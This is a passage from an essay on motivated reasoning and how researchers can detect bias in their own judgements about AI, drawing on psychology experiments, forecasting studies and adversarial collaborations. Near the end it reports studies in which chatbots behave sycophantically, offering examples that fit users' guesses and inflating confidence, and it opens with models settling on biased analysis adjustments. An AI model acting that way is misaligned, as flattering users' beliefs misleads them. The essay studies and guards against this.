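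In one version of the data the exposure was harmful, and adjusting for later medical visits and medication hid some of the harm. In another it was harmless, and the same adjustment made it look harmful. The adjustment was a mistake in both versions, but an analyst who sincerely believed that vaccine data needed it would have made it in both. When the exposure was labelled a vaccine and the adjustment hid the harm, Claude Opus 4.8 settled on it in 66% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 72%. Neither model ever settled on it when it would have made the vaccine look dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't settle on it in either version.

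Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, by which he means protecting an earlier belief. Confirmation bias is a better name, since nothing in the experiment requires the programs to want vaccines to be safe. The check would also work on people. If Tomas discards timed-out test runs when discarding them lowers the agent's score, and keeps them when keeping them lowers it, no honest opinion about time-outs can explain both decisions.

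### A message that should change nothing

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove the effect of people's earlier beliefs without assigning anyone a stake. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), he gave about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people when Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was at the end of his presidency.

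The method has three steps:

1. Each person gives a median guess, meaning a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.
2. They get a message that the answer is above their guess, or that it is below. It comes from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and they don't know which.
3. They estimate the chance that the message came from the source that is always right.

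Suppose someone guesses 60 and reads that the answer is higher. A truthful source would send that message if the answer is above 60, and a lying source would send it if the answer is below 60. She has just said that each has a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change her opinion of the source. The same holds for someone who guesses 45. Their different beliefs about crime don't affect the result, because each message refers to the person's own guess.

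People nonetheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and wider among stronger partisans. Ratings for messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

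Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. This can happen because people who want a number to be high have often guessed too high already. A false message then puts the true number even higher than their guess, which is what they want to believe.

Thaler considered several other explanations. People might have given an average instead of a median, but the results were similar when their guesses were exactly in the middle of the range they thought likely. They might have answered to support their party, but they also revised their own guesses more readily after a welcome message. He found it hardest to rule out that people guessed hastily, then thought harder when they saw the message and moved towards what they had already believed. They spent about 15 seconds on each message, whether welcome or unwelcome, so there is no sign that they thought longer about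 one kind.

Political party may matter here in a way that simple hope does not. In a companion paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) used the same method with more than 1,500 people on subjects such as how many children survive leukaemia. They rated good news 0.2 points *less* likely to be true than bad news, a difference well within the margin of error. In the same research, the gap was 5.3 points in favour of news that suited their party and 8.5 points in favour of news that they had done better than others on the questions.

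The method would transfer easily to AI. Researchers could run a new model on a test, keep the score secret, and ask Mira and Tomas for their median guesses. Suppose she answers 88% and he answers 70%. Each then reads a message that the score is higher or lower than their own guess, and estimates the chance that the message is true. If Mira gives "higher" a 60% chance and "lower" a 45% chance, that 15-point gap would suggest a motive, whereas the 18-point gap between her guess and Tomas's would not. Some questions should ask for error rates instead of scores, in case she just likes large numbers, and others should ask about something neither of them cares about, such as the number of words in the test.

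Thaler's two studies suggest that hoping AI will cure other people's diseases might produce no gap, while staking one's reputation on a method might produce a clear one.

The method has two serious limits. First, individual answers are noisy. Thaler's margin of error implies that they varied by something like 25 points, so reliably detecting a 9-point gap in one person would take roughly 250 questions. The method can show that enthusiasts as a group are biased, but it would rarely show that Mira is. Second, it needs a question with a numerical answer. Mira and Tomas would both accept that the best models averaged 85.8% on the strict version of Humanity's First Exam, but they disagree about what that figure means.

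Experiments in which people receive evidence of known reliability suggest that the usual bias is modest. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, found that people learning political facts revised their beliefs by about 73% as much as Bayes' rule requires and leaned modestly towards what they already believed. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct answer, further evidence against the idea that clever people are the most biased. Someone who says an opponent is ignoring the evidence altogether is claiming much more bias than these experiments usually find.

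### Who is in denial?

In late 2025 Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, argued in VentureBeat that the public had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". He wrote that people were calling AI a bubble and its output "slop" because they feared that humans would no longer be the cleverest beings on the planet. He described denial as the first stage of grief and the talk of a bubble as "a societal defense mechanism".

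Rosenberg also offered some evidence about AI. He said that it was far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier, which is relevant and fits the forecasting record. He cited a survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their spending on AI, but this is weaker evidence because spending reflects what buyers expect rather than what AI can do. He was right that progress wasn't about to stop, as the mathematical results of 2026 showed.

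But none of this supports the diagnosis. People who thought that AI had hit a wall may have been disappointed by GPT-5, which had received mixed reviews that summer, or may simply have believed what they read. Rosenberg wrote that he too felt AI was "getting too smart too fast", but his dread evidently hadn't led him to deny its progress. Most forecasters in the AI Digest survey also feared what they were predicting, and evidently hadn't denied it either.

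Richard Stevens, a lawyer, answered a similar article by Rosenberg in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters. He complained that Rosenberg hadn't named a single denialist. He also noticed that Rosenberg's argument shifted between "denialism", the rejection of established facts, and "denial", a way of coping with distress. Showing that people are distressed doesn't show that they have rejected any facts. Stevens called the label "poisoning the well", meaning that it turns readers against critics before they have heard the criticism.

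Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", also replied, in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She rejected the suggestion that AI's opponents are frightened, ill-informed or engaged in wishful thinking, and pointed out that Rosenberg is the chief executive of an AI company. Her main argument was that he should be discussing the harm done by making and selling these systems. She also refuses to help companies by designing hard tests for them. She is entitled to refuse, but anyone who wants to know what the systems can do still needs those tests.

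More motives are easy to find. Bender has a book to sell, *The AI Con*. The publisher of Stevens's book says it covers AI in the light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so a reader could accuse Stevens of needing machines to fall short. Listing such motives doesn't show whether an AI system can do any particular task.

Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, criticises both his opponents' arguments and their motives. He gives examples of what chatbots can do, and answers the "parrot" argument by saying that a system's results count however it produces them. He then dismisses attempts to play down the AI revolution as "little more than cope". His strongest point against one critic, the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, is that by her own account she had never used ChatGPT. Lack of experience bears directly on how much weight to give someone's opinion of a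 product, and readers don't have to guess at hers, as they would at her feelings.

### Mr Bulver's discovery

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis gave a common version of it the mocking name Bulverism, after an invented character called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver decided that he never needed to refute anyone, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain what had led him to the error.

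Lewis's own example was a bank balance. If he claims to have a lot of money in the bank, a friend may suspect wishful thinking, but can find out only by checking the figures. The wish matters only if the sums turn out to be wrong, in which case it may help to explain the mistake.

Anyone who can check an argument can judge it without considering the motive behind it. Papert said there was some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, but its proofs are still valid. People often can't check the evidence, though. For example, the public can't inspect most of the evidence METR used to estimate how fast Anthropic is speeding up, and few people can test a model that a company hasn't released. They have to decide how far to trust someone who has seen the evidence or tested the model, so that person's motives are relevant.

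### The capital of Maine

A motive may also affect how far people should trust their own judgements. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning and those from Harvard to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

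Vavova takes up his worry in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). An irrelevant influence affects a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true, as Mira's shares have no bearing on whether agents are dependable. If every such influence discredited the belief it affected, almost every belief would be discredited. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went to the other extreme. He thought that if your reasons are good, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to them.

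Vavova replies with the case of someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis is not evidence about which city is the capital, but she should still become less sure that it is Portland. Philosophers call what she learned higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well a person has handled the evidence. David Christensen imagines someone who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes most people get such puzzles wrong. Their reasoning may be flawless, but they would be rash to bet heavily on their answer.

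For Vavova, an irrelevant influence matters when it is evidence of error. Roger White is more sceptical. According to Vavova, White argues in *You just believe that because* that discovering such an influence matters only because of something else, such as the fact that other intelligent people disagree. On White's view, Tomas should be troubled that able researchers reject his opinion, but how he came to hold it gives him no further reason for doubt.

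The experiments on assigned sides favour Vavova here. A random draw left the debaters' two sides 7 points apart on matters of fact, so it had led at least some of them away from what the evidence supported. A debater who hears of this result learns something about their own reliability, even if nobody in the room disagrees with them.

The same experiment suggests how much to adjust. Each side had moved about 3.5 percentage points from 50%. If Mira's job has shifted her log-odds by the same amount, she should lower her 90% to about 89%. Years of commitment may have a larger effect, but the objection "you would say that, wouldn't you?" is no reason for her to drop to 50%.

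Even if reasonable people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, as members of a jury do, Mira or Tomas may still have something to fix. Vavova points out that people can break their own standards. Tomas may reasonably demand many trials before he calls a system dependable, but if he demands a hundred from the agent and one from his planner, something other than his standard produced his verdict.

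### What an interested witness is worth

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean discounting someone's word because that person is biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), he asks how often debunking can justify keeping a belief when others disagree. For testimony about AI, likelihood ratios give a fairly exact answer.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an unreleased model can do a certain task, and hears from someone who has tried it. An enthusiast would say "it can" 95% of the time if that is true, and 60% of the time if it is false. A committed sceptic would admit that it can only 40% of the time if that is true, and 5% of the time if it is false. (These percentages are invented.)

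| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying so if the model can | Chance of saying so if it can't | Listener's new probability that it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast: "it can" | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Enthusiast: "it can't" | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Sceptic: "it can" | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Sceptic: "it can't" | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The enthusiast's "it can" has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, and raises the listener's probability from 50% to only 61%. The sceptic's concession that it can has a ratio of 40/5, or 8, and raises the probability from 50% to 89%. The two speakers are equally biased, in opposite directions, but the sceptic's concession is more informative because the sceptic would seldom have made it if it were false.

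The enthusiast's word is still some evidence that the model can do the task. The word of a person who would say "it can" whatever happened has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the listener at 50%. The listener should take the enthusiast's praise as evidence against the model only if he thinks enthusiasts praise models more often when the models fail. Bulver's followers make this mistake when they treat a motive as a refutation. If five enthusiasts had each tested the model separately and all said "it can", their word would raise the probability to 91%, slightly more than one sceptic's would. The word of five colleagues who had watched the same demonstration would add much less.

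Concessions can also mislead. If a hundred sceptics try a model that can't do the task, about five of them will say it can. A journalist who looks for a converted sceptic is almost certain to find one, so the convert's story is hardly evidence. The 89% applies only to a sceptic whom the listener picked before knowing the answer.

The result also depends on numbers that people seldom measure. If the enthusiast would say "it can" only 30% of the time when that is false, the listener's confidence should rise to 76% instead of 61%. The speaker's record on earlier models is the best guide to that rate. Without a record the listener has to guess, and someone who dislikes the claim can easily guess high. Babcock's litigants expected bias in their opponents but not in themselves, and a listener can overlook their own bias in the same way.

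A speaker's motive is a reason to discount only the claims that rest on the speaker's word. Anthropic stood to gain when its employee Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a cautious listener had some reason to withhold judgement on the first day. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that by the next day independent mathematicians had verified the proof by computer, after which his employer's interest was no longer a reason to doubt it.

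## How can researchers detect and reduce the bias in their own judgement?

A listener can discount Mira's praise of her agent because of her shares, but Mira also has to decide how far to trust her own judgement. Psychologists have good evidence that introspection, the natural way to check whether the shares have affected her opinion, doesn't work. There is less evidence about what works better, and hardly any of it comes from people judging AI.

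### Looking inward and finding nothing

In *The bias blind spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described various biases to people and asked how strongly they and others showed each one. Students rated themselves as less biased than the average American and than their classmates. Travellers at an airport rated themselves as less biased than the other travellers. People who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading about the tendency to do so.

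*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes an experiment that resembles the argument between Mira and Tomas. People took a supposed test of social intelligence, and those who were told they had done well thought the test was more valid than did those who were told they had done badly. When the experimenters explained this bias, participants more readily suspected it in a fellow participant than in themselves. Similarly, doctors think gifts from drug companies sway other doctors more than themselves.

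Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their actions and themselves by introspection. People are mostly unaware of their own biases, so when they introspect they find only good intentions. Tomas correctly remembers trying to be fair to every language model he has tested. But he would remember this even if he had been biased, so the memory is almost no evidence that he was fair.

According to Pronin, teaching people that introspection is unreliable removes the blind spot, but she left open whether they then correct their judgements. *Bias blind spot* describes a questionnaire in which people rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases and are scored on the difference. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between a blind-spot score and how much confirmation bias a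 person showed, so researchers who admit to being biased may not be any less biased.

### Do small biases add up?

Most laboratory effects in this field are modest. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher who used to study how the brain makes decisions, argues that they matter more than they seem to, because answering a question such as how dangerous AI will be takes many steps. People choose how to frame the question, select evidence, evaluate it and remember it. They also rely on other people who have gone through the same steps with their own biases. Herd assigns each step a factor by which bias multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion, then multiplies the factors together.

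| Step | Average scientist | Typical participant in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Evaluating it | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering it | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The same four steps among trusted people | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Total | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Total, if the biases only partly line up | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| What a fair 50% becomes | 70% | 87% |

Herd calls these numbers very rough and invites readers to replace them. He found no usable measurements for framing and few for the social steps. If we keep only his figures for how the typical participant selects, evaluates and remembers evidence, the total is 2.3, and 50% becomes 70% instead of 87%.

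The 1.12 and 1.9 figures also don't measure how much bias changes the odds someone gives a claim. The 1.12 comes from experiments in which people rated welcome evidence about 12% more highly than unwelcome evidence. If someone gives 12% too much weight to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their odds are off by a factor of only 1.05. With a ratio of 100, the factor is 1.7. The 1.9 comes from a review which found that the odds of people choosing an article were about twice as high if it agreed with them. If each article has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, reading four on one side and two on the other multiplies the odds by 2.25, while reading twenty and ten multiplies them by 58. If the extra articles only repeat the earlier ones, they should hardly change the odds.

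The steps may also overlap. If people rate an unwelcome study badly because they remember more objections to it, multiplying the two effects counts one bias twice.

A better test would measure the whole process at once. The tournament debaters framed a question, looked for arguments, weighed them and discussed them with a partner, and their side then moved them from 50% to about 53.5%. That factor of 1.15 is lower than the 1.39 Herd gives even to a very careful person, but the debaters had only 15 minutes, and Herd is thinking of people who have spent years on a question. People with strong opinions do still respond to evidence. In a survey experiment on the minimum wage by Guess and Coppock (2020), people with extreme views moved towards favourable information about as far as moderates did. They moved about half as far towards unfavourable information, but the estimates are too rough to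 be sure of that difference.

Herd is probably right that biases compound, though nobody knows by how much, so researchers have good reason not to rely on a single check. If Tomas judges every paper fairly but reads only the papers his friends send him, that selection can still bias his conclusions.

### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of asking people to be fair. In one experiment, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the methods the same way "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side".

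*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment in which telling people to be objective had no effect. Supporters and opponents each still thought the evidence favoured them. People who instead considered the opposite didn't rate the study that supported their view more highly, and their views didn't become more extreme. Stafford concludes that people already want the truth and only need a method for finding it.

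In later preregistered research, psychologists found little evidence that considering the opposite reduced bias. Participants still preferred to read material that agreed with them and judged it more favourably. Telling them about social norms made them less selective about what they read, but none of the techniques made them judge the evidence more fairly.

Considering the opposite has worked better against anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting relied less on a suggested value after listing arguments against it. That task may be easier because the expert knows which number to argue against and usually has no reason to defend it.

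The technique takes a minute, so it is worth using even on mixed evidence. If Tomas reads that an agent passed a test with 200 tasks and one prompt, he can ask whether he would have accepted the same test as proof that it failed. A common variation is to ask "would I accept this from the rival camp?", but the answer is harder to interpret because Tomas may have good reasons to trust one laboratory more than another. Swapping the result while keeping the source the same avoids that problem.

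### Training and keeping score

Warning people about a bias seldom helps much, but practice with feedback may. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had business students play a detective game that showed them their biased choices and how to avoid them. In an ordinary class, the students also decided whether a racing team should compete in cold weather that would almost certainly wreck its engine. They didn't know the case was connected to the game. Of those who had already played, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who hadn't.

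According to the abstract, training made students 29% less likely to choose the wrong answer, but those percentages work out at 19%. The students also picked their own dates for the game, so they weren't randomly assigned to play it before or after the case. Sellier and colleagues addressed this partly by looking only at students who played within three days of the case, and found a larger gap (48.0% against 72.7%). A harder objection is that the right answer was also the cautious one. Training that only made people less confident would have produced the same result, and the trained students were less confident.

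Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave a 40-minute training session to 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards. But there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions a second time. The analysts showed less bias than the students before the training, even on questions outside their field, which is weak evidence that experience can help.

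The best evidence that training improves judgement comes from forecasting. In tournaments on world politics, Philip Tetlock's team randomly chose which forecasters got a short course in probability. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

Those tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The score they should expect is

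p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what they report, so they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Mira believes 70% and announces 90%, she worsens her expected score by 0.04 on each such question. Scoring doesn't stop her from *believing* 90%, and rewards for accuracy did little to reduce wishful thinking in laboratory experiments. But after fifty forecasts, she can check whether the things she called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time, which she couldn't learn by introspection.

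### Deciding before looking

Several other methods remove the opportunity for bias. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other scientists to adopt blind analysis, which some physicists already used. A colleague or a program disguises the data, for instance by swapping labels or adding a secret number to every result. The researcher fixes bugs, throws out bad runs and chooses a statistical model before seeing the real results.

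Medical trials provide good evidence for a closely related method. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average.

Blinding would mean that Mira decides which test runs to discard while the systems are labelled "A" and "B". This would stop her from looking for bugs only when her agent does badly. She might still recognise her agent from its prose, so a colleague should give her only the outcomes, such as routes and delivery times.

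Researchers can also write down in advance what would count as success. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on large, publicly funded American trials in heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers started to register their plans, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things may also have changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

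Before the next model's release, Tomas could also write down that he will call a model dependable if it solves 95% of the families in Humanity's First Exam on every repeat. He needs to do this before he sees the score, because people find it hard to recover what they expected once they know what happened. In a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew a study's result found it less surprising than people who only imagined it. Explaining how the opposite could have happened reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Even a written threshold leaves some room for interpretation unless it specifies how to measure the result, as Anthropic's "less than two" showed.

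Researchers can also put equal effort into tuning each system they compare, since extra attempts alone can make Mira's agent look better than an equally good planner. Nobody has shown that promising equal effort changes what a researcher believes, but equal tuning does change results. When Gábor Melis and colleagues gave several language model designs the same extensive automatic tuning in 2017, a standard older design beat newer ones that had looked better in earlier papers.

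### Bets and confessions

Two people who bet must agree on terms, and good terms make it hard for the loser to explain away the result, as Bryan Caplan's lost wager on AI exam grades shows. Money also discourages people from saying things they don't believe. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between American Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half, which suggests that much of the gap came from people supporting their party rather than saying what they believed.

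There is less reason to think that betting corrects a sincere belief. A bet also gives a person a new stake in the answer, and people with shares in AI companies may bet against AI as insurance, like the farmers who predicted low wheat prices. Bets work better for public disputes with a clear outcome than for private doubts about what "understanding" means.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is even less effective. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person had an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who were paid more when the person's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more when it was high suggested about $20 if they kept this secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. People who were told about the conflict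 made some allowance for it, but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than those of people who were not told.

The advisers may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, or they may have expected their advice to be discounted and raised it to compensate. Disclosure can still help before any advice is given. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A line about Mira's shares is useful to readers, but it doesn't correct her estimate, and she shouldn't feel that it does.

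### An audit of one's own updates

Tetlock measured whether experts revised their beliefs as much as their own earlier answers implied they should. A researcher can run the same check alone by recording their answers in a notebook.

Suppose Tomas thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent's planning ability is general, meaning it would carry over to problems unlike those the agent has practised on. Before a new test, he writes that a pass would be four times as likely if the ability is general as if it isn't. The agent passes. His odds were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1, so he should raise his estimate to 50%, but he raises it only to 30%.

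In log-odds, his move was ln(0.43/0.25), or 0.54, and the proper move was ln 4, or 1.39. He went 39% of the way.

Now suppose he starts from 20% again, and the agent fails a different test. He had written that a failure would be four times as likely if the ability *isn't* general. His odds should fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, a probability of about 6%, and he gives 6% as his new estimate.

| Result | Proper new belief | His new belief | Share of the proper move |
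|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome (a pass) | 50% | 30% | 39% |
| Welcome (a failure) | 6% | 6% | 100% |

The two results are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so together they should leave his estimate unchanged. But with his habits, one of each lowers it from 20% to about 10%, and three such pairs lower it to 2%.

A single shortfall means little, because Tomas may have learned something about the test that he couldn't have foreseen, such as that the answers had leaked. Falling short on every result doesn't mean much either, since Hill's participants also tended to revise their beliefs too little. The warning sign is a gap between welcome and unwelcome results that persists over many of them. If his shares vary with a standard deviation of 50 points, he needs about 11 results of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 61-point gap, and about 44 of each kind for a 30-point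 gap.

A motivated reader and an honest one with different assumptions can react identically to news, which makes them hard to tell apart. The audit avoids this problem because Tomas has written down his assumptions, including any doubts about whether the test is sound, so he can't appeal to different ones later without saying what changed. He could still bias the ratios without noticing when he writes them. If he always expects little from a test that might embarrass him, the audit won't detect it. Asking Mira to write her own ratios for the same tests would expose that bias. Researchers don't yet know whether keeping such a notebook makes anyone less biased.

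### Two camps and eight weeks

If people see bias better in others than in themselves, an opponent is well placed to spot a researcher's bias. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the largest such collaboration on AI risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

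It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field, while everyone in the concerned group was an expert. For eight weeks they read, forecast, argued online and talked on video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

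| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

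The gap between the two medians, measured in log-odds, narrowed by only about 8%, and even that may not be due to the debate. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The two camps almost agreed about whether AI would outperform people at most kinds of valuable thinking this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a cleverer species has often been fatal for others, and was more willing to trust arguments with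 many steps.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Another informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. Being swayed by peers could be conformity, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take the change as a sign of surprising news.

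Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also mention motivated reasoning, citing Kunda, as a possible reason why participants' views didn't move. The study can't show that this was the reason, because it recruited people who disagreed and had no comparison group that skipped the debate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped to find the concerned participants. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, which makes it less plausible that their views stayed put because they hadn't listened. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

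### What two rival essays had in common

A less formal attempt in 2025 found more agreement, partly because it dealt with the near future. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Three of the people behind the scenario published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted it from conversations with them, and they rewrote it until it represented their views.

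It grew out of a workshop at which members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Both camps thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Both thought AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as people intend, was unsolved.

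Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because a forecast that something is "possible" or wouldn't be "that surprising" is compatible with almost any result. One of the firmer forecasts was that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed when OpenAI released solved problems in October 2026. Working with an opponent can remove errors that only one side has a reason to make, but here both sides made the same error.

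The two camps still have a deeper disagreement, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls "paradigmatic". The scenario's side expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks its opponents' reasons why AI can't do particular things would then no longer matter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a middle ground is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. A joint statement can at least help both camps identify which of next year's results they don't need to argue about.

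### An assistant that agrees

Researchers can consult a chatbot when their opponents are busy, but chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means giving answers that suit what the user seems to believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can mislead even a perfectly rational user.

They used a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. With numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the guess, while 125,000 fit the real rule. If the chatbot had picked its example at random from those that fit the rule, 8, 10, 12 would be about 2,600 times more likely under the guess, and the person would be right to feel almost certain. But the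 chatbot picked the example to fit the guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the example is no evidence for the guess.

In the experiment, 557 people worked on the puzzle with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that had one of five sets of instructions.

| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random examples that fitted the rule | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
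| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as it normally does | 5.9% |

More people dropped out of the group given random examples, which could make that group look better than it was. Even if everyone who dropped out had been wrong, at least 25% of the group would have found the rule. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic ones.

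The results suggest that people who want a critical opinion from a chatbot do better to withhold their own opinion than to tell it to disagree with them, as they often do. An assistant told to argue against Tomas still selects its evidence according to his opinion. He would learn more by asking it to list the ten largest tests of planning agents, with their results, than by asking why he might be wrong about planning agents. He can also ask the question both ways, in separate conversations. In an example from Batista and Griffiths, a chatbot gives an encouraging answer when asked whether films are getting longer, and another when asked whether they are getting shorter.

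Researchers shouldn't judge an AI assistant by how helpful it feels. In research that Batista and Griffiths cite, people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Researchers also shouldn't rely on the assistant to judge whether it has made a text neutral. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had language models rewrite news to make it more acceptable to conservatives. Reframing the issue reduced the bias that human readers perceived, but models simulating those readers showed a much larger drop.

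An assistant that serves both sides of an argument has less reason to favour either. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between groups of psychologists. Mira and Tomas could give one chatbot both of their test plans, with the names removed, and ask which decisions would change the result.

### A procedure for the next result

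The steps below take perhaps half an hour per test. They assume that the researcher has something at stake and can't tell by introspection whether it affects their judgement.

1. Before the test, write down the claim, the score that would support it, the number of runs and the rule for discarding any of them.
2. Write down how likely the claim is now, and how many times likelier a pass and a failure would each be if it were true than if it were false. Mark which result would be welcome.
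3. Give every system the same number of attempts and the same hours of tuning, or let a rival tune their own.
4. Have a colleague hide which system is which until all the decisions about bugs and bad runs are final.
5. When the result arrives, ask whether the same methods would have been convincing if the result had gone the other way.
6. Work out the new probability from the figures in step 2, then write down the probability that actually seems right. If they differ, give the reason in one sentence.
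7. If an AI system helps with any of this, ask it for evidence without revealing the hoped-for answer.
8. After a dozen welcome and a dozen unwelcome results, compare the average share of the proper move for each kind, and show the notebook to somebody who expected the opposite.
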